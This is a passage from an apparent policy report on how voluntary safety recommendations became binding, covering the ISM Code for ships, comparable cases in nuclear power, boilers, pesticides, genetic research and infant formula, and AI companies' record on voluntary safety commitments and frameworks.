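The ferry Estonia sank in September 1994, four months after the conference, although some accounts, including *One size fits all* (Størkersen, Antonsen and Kongsvik, 2016), also credit its loss with accelerating the IMO's work on the code. The sinking may have hastened enforcement in Europe, where the European Union made the code compulsory for car ferries on regular services from July 1996.

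### How governments met the objections

In April 1992 Japan and Greece argued that SOLAS was the wrong treaty because it dealt with ships, not private companies. Japan seems to have objected more to the legal form than to the content. A year earlier it had supported the British proposals and presented to the IMO its own voluntary code for passenger ships, which provided for a safety manager ashore.

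The IMO's staff wrote a paper on the legal options, and the working group chose to add a separate chapter to SOLAS. The chapter regulates the company through its ships, because a ship can't get a safety management certificate unless the company that operates it has one too.

Greece also doubted that a flag state could check a company based in another country. If a firm in Piraeus manages a ship registered in Panama, Panama has to assess an office where its officials have no authority. The chapter allows the flag state to appoint a classification society or ask another government to carry out the assessment. According to IMO's *Assessment of the impact and effectiveness of implementation of the ISM Code* (2005), 26 of the 32 governments that answered a survey had delegated work under the code to classification societies, and 6 had asked other governments for help.

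INTERTANKO had asked for concise guidelines that did not reduce the captain's responsibility for safety. The drafters, who worked from a short Nordic text in 1988, could easily agree to this, and the code has a section on the captain's authority. The code's two starting dates also gave owners of ordinary cargo ships four more years to prepare.

Sharma's account does not explain why Greece and Japan gave way. Official records show what delegates said in meetings, but rarely their instructions from home or what other governments offered them in private.

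### Why the answer changed

Britain asked the IMO for much the same measures before and after the fire, so the standing of either is unlikely to explain why governments first refused and then agreed.

Sharma argues that the Scandinavian Star disaster shaped the code more than the Herald disaster did, and that the rules could not have become mandatory without it. The sequence of events supports the first claim. The Herald disaster killed more people but led only to voluntary guidance on management, so the number of deaths can't have been decisive. The archives can't establish the second claim, because other things also changed between 1988 and 1991.

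One factor was the number of governments pressing for a binding rule. The Norwegian inquiry reported that British officials felt other countries had treated the lessons of the Herald of Free Enterprise as relevant only to Britain. That view was harder to maintain after a second ferry disaster elsewhere, on the Scandinavian Star. Britain could regulate the Herald's owner directly because the ship was British, but the Scandinavian Star was registered in the Bahamas, which gave Norway an additional reason to want an international rule.

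In 1991 the Nordic countries pointed out that many shipping companies were adopting ISO 9000, a series of international quality management standards from outside shipping. The Nordic countries borrowed its ideas of internal audits, regular reviews by managers and independent verification. Unlike a general instruction to manage safely, these gave governments a practical way to check how a company was run. Companies had probably begun to adopt the standards for reasons unrelated to the fire.

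The IMO's environment committee was also moving towards binding rules. In November 1990 it asked the safety committee to consider mandatory management rules for oil tankers, before the Norwegian inquiry's recommendations had reached the IMO. Because the request singled out tankers, the Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989 may have influenced it more than the ferry fire did, although Sharma does not examine this.

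British persistence probably helps to explain the code's content. When governments became willing to act, Britain had draft wording ready and had already used it in a national law. The Channel's traffic lanes were likewise in place before the wrecks of 1971. Persistence can't explain the timing, though, because Britain was as persistent in 1988 as in 1991.

The code also required little of many companies. In the IMO's survey, 36 percent of 39 shipping companies said they had a safety management system before the code, and another 41 percent had something similar. These companies volunteered for the survey and were probably more careful than average. On average, they reported spending about $9,000 per ship to introduce the code and a little over $4,000 per ship each year after that. For a company with 33 ships, the survey average, the continuing cost is roughly $140,000 a year. Costs this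 low may be why the objections Sharma records were mainly about jurisdiction and flexibility.

Even so, many companies waited for the legal deadline. The largest group in the survey began work on the code in 1996, and most companies obtained their certificates in 1998. Activity then slowed before rising again towards the second deadline in 2002. The IMO had recommended safety management since 1989, so its endorsement was apparently not enough to get most of these companies certified early.

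We cannot tell from the archives what governments would have accepted without the fire. They might have made the code compulsory a few years later, perhaps after the Estonia sank.

### Did the code make ships safer?

IMO's *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management* (2024), which a panel of outside experts wrote, reports that the world fleet lost about 200 ships a year thirty years ago and 26 in 2023. The International Chamber of Shipping's *IMO Conventions Effective Implementation* (2014) claims "clear correlations" between the ISM Code, new rules on crew training and a fall in serious accidents. The Chamber represents shipowners and helped to write the 1982 code. The training rules took effect only 17 months before the ISM Code, so it is impossible to tell from a fall in accidents after 1998 which of them helped.

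Other accident figures are less encouraging. *The effectiveness of the ISM Code* (Bhattacharya, 2012) cites insurance data in which total losses fell after 1998 but serious losses, such as those from collisions, rose more than fourfold. Better reporting or a larger fleet could explain some of that rise.

The two starting dates allow a better test, because for four years some ships had to comply and others did not. Mejia (2005), in *Evaluating the ISM Code Using Port State Control Statistics*, compared the two groups' port inspection results, most closely in Sweden. These inspections are unannounced, so crews can't prepare for them as they can for an audit. Mejia counted all faults, not just missing safety documents. After 1998, the ships under the code tended to have fewer faults and detentions, but some differences were not statistically significant.

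Another weakness of the comparison is that governments chose the first group by type of ship. Oil companies, for instance, inspect the tankers they hire, which could improve tankers' results whether or not the code worked. Mejia concluded only that the code had the potential to make ships safer.

Tzannatos and Kokotos (2009), in *Analysis of accidents in Greek shipping during the pre- and post-ISM period*, studied 268 accidents to Greek ships from 1993 to 2006. Investigators had blamed people for 63.9 percent of the accidents before the code and 51.7 percent afterwards, a difference that was just statistically significant (p = 0.045). A share can fall because other accidents become more common, however, so the numbers behind it matter:

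| | Before the code | After the code |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents blamed on people | 76 | 77 |
| Other accidents | 43 | 72 |
| Accidents blamed on people, per year | 14 | 9 |
| Other accidents, per year | 8 | 8 |

The annual figures are based on the assumption that the first period ended in June 1998. They suggest a real fall of about a third in accidents caused by people and no similar fall in other accidents, as would be expected if the management code worked. But the figures aren't adjusted for changes in the size of the Greek fleet, and the improvement was almost entirely among tankers and passenger ferries. Among other ships, the share of accidents blamed on people barely changed, from 49.3 to 48.7 percent. Most of these ships were bulk carriers, which also had to comply from 1998. The fall may therefore be partly due to other measures aimed at tankers and ferries.

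In *Does ratification matter and do major conventions improve safety and decrease pollution*, Knapp and Franses (2009) used a broader statistical model covering 50,367 accidents and pollution incidents from 1977 to 2007. They found that safety generally improved as more countries ratified a shipping convention, but the immediate effects of new rules were mixed.

The code may also work better for some dangers than for others. On passenger ships in Norwegian waters, injuries fell after 2000 while groundings, collisions and other ship accidents became more frequent. Størkersen and her colleagues interviewed 47 regulators, managers and crew members to find out why. They concluded that written procedures help with tasks such as mooring when the crew has enough time and the procedures match good seamanship, but that too many procedures on the bridge can interfere with navigation.

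This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not ask their interviewees about the two kinds of accident. Their accident figures also start after the code took effect, so they don't allow a before-and-after comparison. Norwegian counties generally award ferry routes to the cheapest bidder and fine operators for delays, which could also make navigation riskier.

### Paperwork and audits

Complaints about paperwork appear in almost every study of the code. In the IMO's 2024 study, 273 seafarers answered a question about what needed improvement, and 27.5 percent mentioned excessive paperwork. One complained of a 29-page form for familiarising people with a ship. The question invited criticism, so the percentage doesn't measure how many seafarers dislike the code overall. Nine of the respondents praised the code anyway.

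The 2005 survey had the opposite bias. Most answers were favourable, but the experts who ran it said this did not match their own experience. They suspected that people who had benefited from the code were more likely to reply. They also found 257 seafarers' questionnaires that looked like duplicates or seemed to have been filled in under someone's direction.

Some of the paperwork results from how governments made the code enforceable. Auditors who visit for a day or two can't observe how a crew behaves over a year, but they can check whether it has filled in its forms. This gives companies that want to pass a reason to add checklists after every incident. One company representative told the 2024 panel that managers ashore face this pressure. Seafarers in several studies said the resulting procedures did not describe how they actually worked.

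The audits are also uneven. In the 2024 study, one organisation found breaches of the code in about 9 percent of its checks and another in 45 to 50 percent. The second may have checked worse ships, but a fivefold gap suggests that some auditors are stricter than others.

The panel also read 65 accident reports and found that safety management had contributed to 53 of the accidents. It had selected almost all of them because they mentioned safety management, so the proportion is a poor guide to accidents in general. More usefully, the panel judged that an inspection before the accident could have found the problem in 37 cases, and perhaps in another 13.

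According to the 2024 study, oil companies developed their own assessment scheme for tanker operators partly because they lacked confidence in certification under the code. An operator that does badly in the assessment may lose business, which gives it a stronger reason to improve than an audit it expects to pass. Owners of other ships often have no customers who assess them this way.

In July 2026 an IMO sub-committee began revising the guidelines on how companies and governments should apply the code. ABS's *Brief* (2026) gives 2028 as the target for finishing the revision. The 2024 panel had recommended involving seafarers in writing their ships' procedures and requiring auditors to watch emergency drills.

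## Cases from nuclear power, boilers, pesticides, genetic research and infant formula

Most international recommendations about ships since the 1960s have gone through the IMO, so it is hard to tell how another kind of issuing body would have fared. In other industries, engineers, biologists, power companies and other UN agencies have all issued safety recommendations, some with the support of nearly every government and some with no government support.

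### Warning other countries of a nuclear accident

In 1982 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the model for some proposed international AI agencies, asked governments whether they could cope with a major radiation accident. According to the US Congress's audit office (GAO 1985), 44 of 56 countries said they might need outside help.

The agency then had experts write two sets of guidelines. IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) covered matters such as who would command foreign rescue teams and who would pay for them. Its *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) covered when a country should warn its neighbours and what it should tell them. Both were models for agreements that governments could sign, alter or ignore. Experts from 19 countries, including the Soviet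 Union, took part in the meetings on notification.

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government had helped to draft the guidelines, but it took nearly three days to disclose the accident. Reporters later asked Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, whether a treaty would have made any difference. He replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation", according to the Los Angeles Times article *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

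Governments created that obligation within six months. On 21 May 1986, the IAEA's board called for two treaties that took the guidelines into account (IAEA Bulletin, 1986). Experts from 62 countries had drafts ready by mid-August (Watanabe, *Multilateral conventions*). Governments adopted both treaties by consensus on 26 September, and 50 countries signed immediately. The notification treaty took effect on 27 October, 21 months after the IAEA published the guidelines, and the assistance treaty followed in February 1987. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties to the notification treaty.

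The new treaty reused much of the 1985 text. Under the guidelines, a country should report a release of radioactive material that might cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance". The treaty has essentially the same test and a similar list of facts to report, including the nature of the accident, the weather and any measures to protect the public. Unlike the guidelines, which only suggested that countries notify their neighbours, the treaty requires them to notify any country that the fallout might reach.

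Several governments wanted to cover accidents with nuclear weapons and lower the threshold for reporting, but the conference deferred these proposals. The lawyer Berthold Moser, in a collection from the Nuclear Energy Agency (2019), regretted the omission of weapons but explained that the nuclear powers would not accept international rules on their armed forces. Those powers promised instead to disclose any weapons accident that seemed likely to affect a neighbour.

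The treaty might not have shortened the Soviet delay. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation, said officials had not understood the scale of the accident or realised that contamination would leave the country. If so, they would not have known that the duty applied to them.

The guidelines may also have mattered less than their reuse suggests. Neighbouring European countries had been signing their own notification agreements since 1977, so diplomats could have found a model elsewhere. The treaty also requires very little of a government until it has an accident. It needed the consent of only three countries to take effect, so the figure of 21 months exaggerates how quickly governments in general accepted it.

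The IAEA had much more difficulty with its recommendations on guarding nuclear material against theft and sabotage, first published in 1972. The 1979 treaty required physical protection only during international transport. In 2001 a working group proposed extending the treaty to material and plants within each country, but advised against making the agency's detailed recommendations compulsory. The 2005 amendment instead contains general principles that governments must apply "insofar as reasonable and practicable". One article in the Nuclear Energy Agency's collection warns that governments could use this phrase to evade the principles whenever they like.

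That amendment took effect only in 2016. The delay was partly procedural, because two-thirds of the parties had to ratify it, but procedure can't explain why negotiators weakened the wording. Governments were apparently willing to promise a warning after an accident, but much less willing to be bound by international rules on how to guard their own plants. The IAEA had issued the recommendations in both cases.

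### An institute run by the power companies

After a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By December, power companies had founded their own issuing body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American company that operates a power reactor belongs to it.

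About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other companies' plants. The team spends a couple of weeks watching how people work. INPO then grades the plant and gives the results to the company's chief executive. It does not publish the grades, but it has announced them at private meetings of the industry's chief executives, so a chief executive whose plant got a poor grade has to face the others. The companies also jointly own an insurer that covers only INPO members and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

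Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on more than a hundred interviews, describes the nuclear industry's safety practices before 1979 as appalling and INPO as a powerful force for improvement. The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all. Potoski and Prakash would expect a club with outside inspections and penalties to change its members' behaviour more than a club without them, such as Responsible Care in its early years.

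Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent Philadelphia Electric's directors a scathing letter, and the company's top executives soon left. The company was already losing money on the idle plant when the letter arrived, so it is hard to say what INPO could have achieved without the NRC.

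The same problem affects the industry's overall record. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. But the NRC had tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and in the 1990s several states began to open their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners another reason to keep their reactors running.

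Critics also doubted that the transformation was complete. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a group that campaigns against government failures, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that at least 62 plants had not fully carried out. POGO was attacking the NRC, and one of its main examples was the performance of emergency sumps, which collect cooling water after a leak. INPO concentrated more on how people operated plants, so POGO's criticism and the account of a transformation could both be right.

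### One boiler code for many states

Thousands of steam boilers exploded in the nineteenth century. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). ASME is a private society, and its boiler code is now law in almost every American state.

The society could draw on earlier boiler standards, which an insurance company had written in 1888 and the boiler manufacturers' association had adopted the next year. Those standards did not produce a common national rule. After the Brockton explosion, Massachusetts wrote its own boiler code, and Ohio, Michigan and others followed with different ones, so a manufacturer had to satisfy each state where it wanted to sell. Brennan, in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, quotes an industry campaigner who had seen a boiler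 with 22 stamps on it.

In 1911 ASME's president, Edward Meier, proposed a single boiler code. Meier also ran a boiler company and was active in the manufacturers' association. The committee that wrote the code had eight members, including two boiler manufacturers, a steel producer, an insurance engineer and two professors. It published the first edition, a book of 114 small pages, in 1915.

The code had no legal force until a state adopted it. California adopted the 1914 edition by naming it in its safety orders, with changes that applied only to existing boilers. According to *Century Jurisdiction*, by the California Department of Industrial Relations, the only objection came from western manufacturers, who feared that eastern firms would take over the market. Yet the state's largest manufacturer built more boilers in the next three years than in the previous ten, at 30 percent lower cost.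 Those years probably overlapped with the First World War, which could have raised demand anyway.

State officials made adopting the boiler code more useful by agreeing on inspections. In 1919 they formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, with the aim of "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". A boiler that passed inspection where it was made could be sold in other participating states without repeating the inspection.

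By 1982, 46 states had adopted the code. The National Board's *Synopsis of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Laws, Rules and Regulations* (2024) shows that every state except Idaho now requires at least some ASME stamps. The requirements still vary, and Wyoming, for instance, requires stamps on pressure vessels but not on boilers.

States also decide which edition of the ASME code they enforce. The Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules' *522 CMR 2.00* adopts the 2019 edition for power boilers, while the Illinois General Assembly's *Administrative Code* names the 2025 edition and excludes later ones. ASME can't change the law in either state by revising its code.

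The spread of ASME's code looks like a solution to a coordination problem, since manufacturers gained more from having a single rule than from having the rule they preferred. The manufacturers' own standard of 1889 came before states had conflicting laws, when there was less to gain from uniformity. That could explain why ASME succeeded later, without giving much credit to its reputation. Regulators may also have had few alternatives. In Nader's *ASME Engineers Facing Off*, a federal official calls ASME's standards "the only game in town".

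A lawsuit provides more direct evidence that the society's name mattered. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. In 1971 it lost an important customer to a smaller firm, Hydrolevel, whose device had a time delay. One of McDonnell & Miller's vice-presidents was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee for that part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, and the company then wrote to ASME asking whether a device with a time delay complied with the code.

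The chairman drafted the answer himself, and it went out on ASME's stationery with an employee's signature. The answer effectively declared Hydrolevel's product unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage customers, and Hydrolevel still had trouble selling the device after it asked for a correction. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held ASME liable because its officials had acted with the weight of its reputation behind them.

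Customers would surely have paid less attention to the same opinion on McDonnell & Miller's own letterhead. They may have heeded ASME's opinion because they trusted its engineers, or only because they worried about buying a device that state law would not allow. By then the society's reputation and the code's legal force were hard to separate.

The case also shows a danger in turning private standards into law. In *Federal Agency Interaction with Private Standard-Setting Organizations in Health and Safety Regulation*, ACUS, a federal body, warns American regulators that seeking consensus can produce standards that suit business but are unfit for regulation. It recommends judging each standard separately, however well known the organisation behind it.

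### Exports of dangerous chemicals

In the 1980s a company could often sell a pesticide abroad after its own government had banned it. Many importing countries had few officials who could assess the danger. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) responded with voluntary rules on sharing information.

FAO's *International code of conduct on the distribution and use of pesticides* traces the decision to write a code to a meeting of governments in October 1982. The agrochemical industry helped prepare the code, and FAO's members adopted it in 1985. The decision came two years before the Bhopal disaster of December 1984, although Peter Hough, a political scientist, describes the code as inspired by Bhopal. The disaster may have won the code more support.

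UNEP issued similar guidelines for chemicals in 1987. In 1989 both agencies added a procedure called *prior informed consent*. A chemical can go on a shared list if governments ban or severely restrict it to protect health or the environment. Every importing country then receives information about the chemical and announces whether it will accept shipments. Governments of exporting countries are supposed to make their companies follow that decision.

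The industry's main trade association, now called CropLife International, required its members to support the code, according to Beyond Pesticides, an American campaign group. This requirement shows that the industry adopted the code, but not how companies sold pesticides in village shops.

At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments called for a binding version of the consent procedure by 2000. They negotiated one between March 1996 and March 1998 and adopted it in Rotterdam that September. The treaty took effect only in February 2004, fifteen years after the voluntary procedure began. According to the Rotterdam Convention's official history, governments ran the new procedure voluntarily in the meantime, and more than 170 countries named authorities to handle it.

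Hough notes that the treaty gave legal force to the code's Article 9, on information and consent. Much of the rest, including advice on packaging, advertising and protective clothing, remained voluntary. FAO had issued the whole code as one document, so FAO's standing can't explain why governments selected that article.

Article 9 had some advantages. It dealt with trade between countries, where one government can't solve the problem alone, and it left every government free to accept or refuse a chemical. Enforcing advice on protective clothing would have required inspectors on millions of farms. The European Community had also made prior informed consent compulsory for its own exporters in 1992, so European companies and governments had a reason to want competitors elsewhere to follow the same procedure. Drezner would give Europe's large market more credit than he would give FAO or UNEP.

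Making the list binding also made it harder to extend. The parties add chemicals by consensus, so a few governments can block a listing. Since 2006, some have repeatedly blocked the listing of chrysotile asbestos, which causes cancer, even though listing it would not ban it.

### The biologists' pause

In July 1974 a committee of American biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere not to make certain combinations of DNA until they understood the hazards better. Researchers had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria, and the committee feared that these combinations might spread antibiotic resistance or cancer-causing genes.

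The pause was voluntary, but no breach came to light. Few laboratories could do the work in 1974, and their scientists knew one another. A biologist who broke the pause would also have found it hard to benefit, because scientists get credit by publishing, and publishing would have revealed the breach.

In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists from the United States and abroad but also a few lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the genetic research, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. Safer experiments could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier ones would need sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous would have to wait.

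The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) used these ideas in its June 1976 guidelines. A university that broke the guidelines could lose its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher in Los Angeles, used altered genes to treat two patients abroad without his university's permission, and the NIH later took away some of his funding.

The precautions could put researchers who followed them at a disadvantage. In 1978 a Harvard team wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria, which under the guidelines required the highest level of containment. The team flew to a British military laboratory to do the experiment, but contamination ruined it. Genentech, a new company in California, and its academic partners succeeded first, using a gene they had built from chemicals, which the guidelines hardly restricted.

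The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research more widely, but none passed, partly because biologists lobbied against them. The NIH instead set up a voluntary scheme in which companies could register their projects and keep trade secrets confidential. Some local governments went further, and in 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city, including companies.

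It is unclear how much of this was due to the biologists' standing. People had good reason to listen to them, since hardly anyone else understood the experiments. The biologists also had an interest in writing rules before politicians did, and lawyers at Asilomar had warned them that they might be liable for accidents. But they could only ask for restraint. The NIH made the precautions compulsory for universities by making them a condition of funding. Companies didn't depend on that money, so Congress would have had to pass a law to bind them.

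The rules also became easier to follow, because the NIH began relaxing its guidelines in late 1978 as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were less dangerous than the biologists had feared. Asilomar therefore provides little evidence about whether researchers would have kept to strict precautions for decades, or whether companies would have once there was a large market for the products.

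### Marketing infant formula

In 1981 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) voted 118 to 1 for a code on marketing infant formula, with the United States opposed and 3 members abstaining. Doctors and campaigners had argued since the early 1970s that advertising led mothers to give up breastfeeding, and that babies died when families mixed the powder with dirty water or over-diluted it to save money.

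Governments, UN agencies, campaigners and manufacturers had discussed the subject in Geneva in 1979, and the WHO and UNICEF then led the drafting. Under the code, companies should not advertise formula to the public or give mothers free samples, and health workers should not accept gifts for promoting it. Companies are also expected to follow the code whether or not their governments pass a law.

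According to a count by the WHO, UNICEF and a network of campaign groups, 146 of 194 countries (75 percent) had at least some of the code in law by March 2024, but only 33 (17 percent) had laws that substantially matched it. So at most about 28 percent of the governments that voted for the code in 1981 had such laws. The United States has not put the code into law.

Laws do not guarantee compliance either. Viet Nam bans advertising formula for children under two, but in a survey that the WHO and UNICEF published in 2022, 92 percent of the women questioned there had seen or heard formula marketing in the previous year. Some had probably seen advertisements for milk for older children, which companies can sell under the same brand. In Britain, whose law is weaker, the figure was 84 percent.

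Following the code would cost companies money because it restricts how they sell a profitable product. They responded more when refusing to follow it lost them sales. Campaigners had started a boycott of Nestlé, the largest manufacturer, in 1977. They suspended it in 1984 after the company promised to follow the code in developing countries, and resumed it in 1988 because they thought Nestlé was breaking that promise.

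The code's legal form may also have held it back. Under Article 22 of the WHO's constitution, a regulation binds every member that does not reject it by a deadline, much like tacit acceptance at the IMO. The WHO's executive board considered this option but chose a recommendation, which it expected to win wider support. As a result, each country had to pass its own law to make the code binding, and a government that did nothing had no obligation.

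A regulation might have been more effective in countries that supported the code but never found time to legislate. It would have been less effective where governments were protecting an industry, because they could have rejected it. Opposition from a country with a large market can also discourage other governments. The New York Times reported in 2018 that American officials had threatened Ecuador with trade measures if it proposed a WHO resolution on breastfeeding. Ecuador dropped the proposal, and Russia introduced it instead.

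### Comparing the cases

| Recommendation | Issuing body | What became binding | Another reason for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings of nuclear accidents, 1985 | IAEA | A treaty, in 1986 | Chernobyl, and a low cost |
| Good practice at reactors, from 1979 | INPO | Terms of membership and insurance | The NRC could close a plant |
| Boiler code, 1915 | ASME | State laws | Manufacturers wanted one national market |
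| Consent to chemical imports, 1989 | FAO and UNEP | A treaty, in 2004 | Europe had already bound its exporters |
| Precautions in genetic research, 1975 | Biologists at Asilomar | Conditions of NIH grants, in 1976 | Universities needed the money |
| Limits on marketing formula, 1981 | WHO | Closely matching laws in 33 countries by 2024 | Sellers would lose income, and each country had to legislate |

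The WHO had more formal authority than ASME or the biologists, and almost every government that voted supported its code. Yet ASME's code became law in a much larger share of the places it might have covered. This doesn't mean that authority is useless, because the WHO was asking for something harder. Its code could be expected to reduce formula companies' sales, whereas boiler manufacturers could expect to sell more under a common code.

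The IAEA and FAO allow fairer comparisons because each issued one recommendation that became a firm obligation and others that governments kept weak or voluntary. The recommendations that became obligations asked governments to share information and respect each other's decisions. The others would have intervened more in how each country guarded its nuclear plants or supervised its farms.

These five cases don't give a success rate, because a different choice of five industries could have produced five failures. ASME alone had published more than 400 codes and standards by 1982, so measuring how often states adopt its recommendations would require checking the rest.

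## What AI companies have done with safety recommendations

ASME's boiler code was not binding until a state adopted it, and many AI safety recommendations also began as voluntary. Two White House administrations, several other governments, non-profit groups and an intelligence agency have asked *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to take precautions that no law required at the time. Most of these requests went to the same few companies.

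### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to try to provoke dangerous behaviour in their own models before release (*red-teaming*) and to protect their models' *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. Other commitments included labelling AI-made images and reporting publicly on what models can do. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

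*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked each company against them, using the company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

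The 16 companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13. All 16 had made essentially the same promises to the same White House administration, so the differences must come from the companies.

Early signatories averaged 69 percent, and the September group averaged 45 percent. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, a trade association for frontier developers, averaged 74 percent, and the others averaged 41 percent. These are nearly the same finding, because six of the seven early signatories belonged to the forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent, below the September group's average. The forum publishes technical guidance that may help its members keep such promises, but its members are mostly very large companies, with more staff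 to do safety work and write about it.

Scores varied just as much from one promise to another:

| What a company had to show | Companies that showed it, of 16 |
|---|---|
| Public reports on its model's capabilities | 16 |
| Membership of a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Membership of a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Red-teaming for every kind of risk the White House listed | 2 |
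| Sharing non-public safety information with the government | 2 |
| A programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support for efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies scored best on the commitments that required little of them. Publishing a report on a model's capabilities also advertises the model, and every company earned the point for the forum commitment by belonging to a consortium under the US AI Safety Institute, a government body.

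The commitment with the highest average score, 92 percent, was labelling AI-made audio and images. Half of the companies made no such models and automatically got full marks, worth 4 of their 30 points, but the other eight still averaged 84 percent. Many of them used a labelling standard from an industry coalition, and six sat on its steering committee. A label is more useful if other companies' software can read it, so labelling was partly a coordination problem, and the companies already had a standard they could share.

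The companies' lowest average score was for protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report this average as both 17 percent and 22.9 percent, but only 17 percent fits their other numbers. Three companies met two of the three indicators, eleven met none, and the remaining two can have met only one each, which gives 8 points out of a possible 48.

A low score here may only mean that a company did not disclose what it had done. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. Half of the companies also scored zero on bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report faults. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for those scores, because a bounty only works if outsiders know about it.

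Vague wording caused the opposite error. The companies had promised to work on "protecting children", and Meta got the point for partnering with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step because the White House had not defined what would be enough.

The scores also can't measure the effect of the promises, since companies might have done many of these things anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, listing what they did to meet each one.

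### Testing by government institutes

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet let Britain's AI Safety Institute do so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Anthropic later let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

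OpenAI and Anthropic signed more specific agreements with the American institute in August 2024. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute* reports that the institute would get access to new models before and after release, and would advise the companies on how to make the models safer. These agreements earned the two companies their points for sharing information with the government.

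An institute's advice to an AI company resembles an NTSB recommendation because it comes from an outside body that has examined the product. But the NTSB publishes its recommendations, and the FAA has to answer them. If an institute advises a company in private and neither publishes the exchange, outsiders can't calculate an acceptance rate or tell whether the company had good reasons for rejecting any of the advice.

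### Safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

In May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that was much easier to check. At a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, they agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists among the signatories American firms such as Amazon and Microsoft, as well as Mistral in France, Naver in South Korea and Zhipu in China. Four more companies signed later.

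A framework describes how a company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about them. For example, a framework might set a threshold for how much a model can help somebody make a biological weapon, and list the security measures and limits on use the company must have in place once a model crosses that threshold.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before the summit, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The governments were therefore asking other companies to do what the leading ones already did, much as Trinity House had written down steering rules that many sailors already followed.

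In a later edition, METR counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories to the Seoul commitments, or 60 percent. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI on devices. Three of the 12 had acted before they made the commitments, so the commitments can account for frameworks at no more than 9 of the other 17 signatories.

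This is a poor result for a promise that was specific, public and fairly easy to keep. The companies that broke it faced no penalty. Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no framework in July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, reviewed nine developers.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) averages the grades of seven outside experts. It includes a grade for safety frameworks, which can be compared with the grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025):

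| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C+ | C |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | C− |
| xAI | Yes | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | D− | D− |
| Mistral | Yes | Not graded | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |

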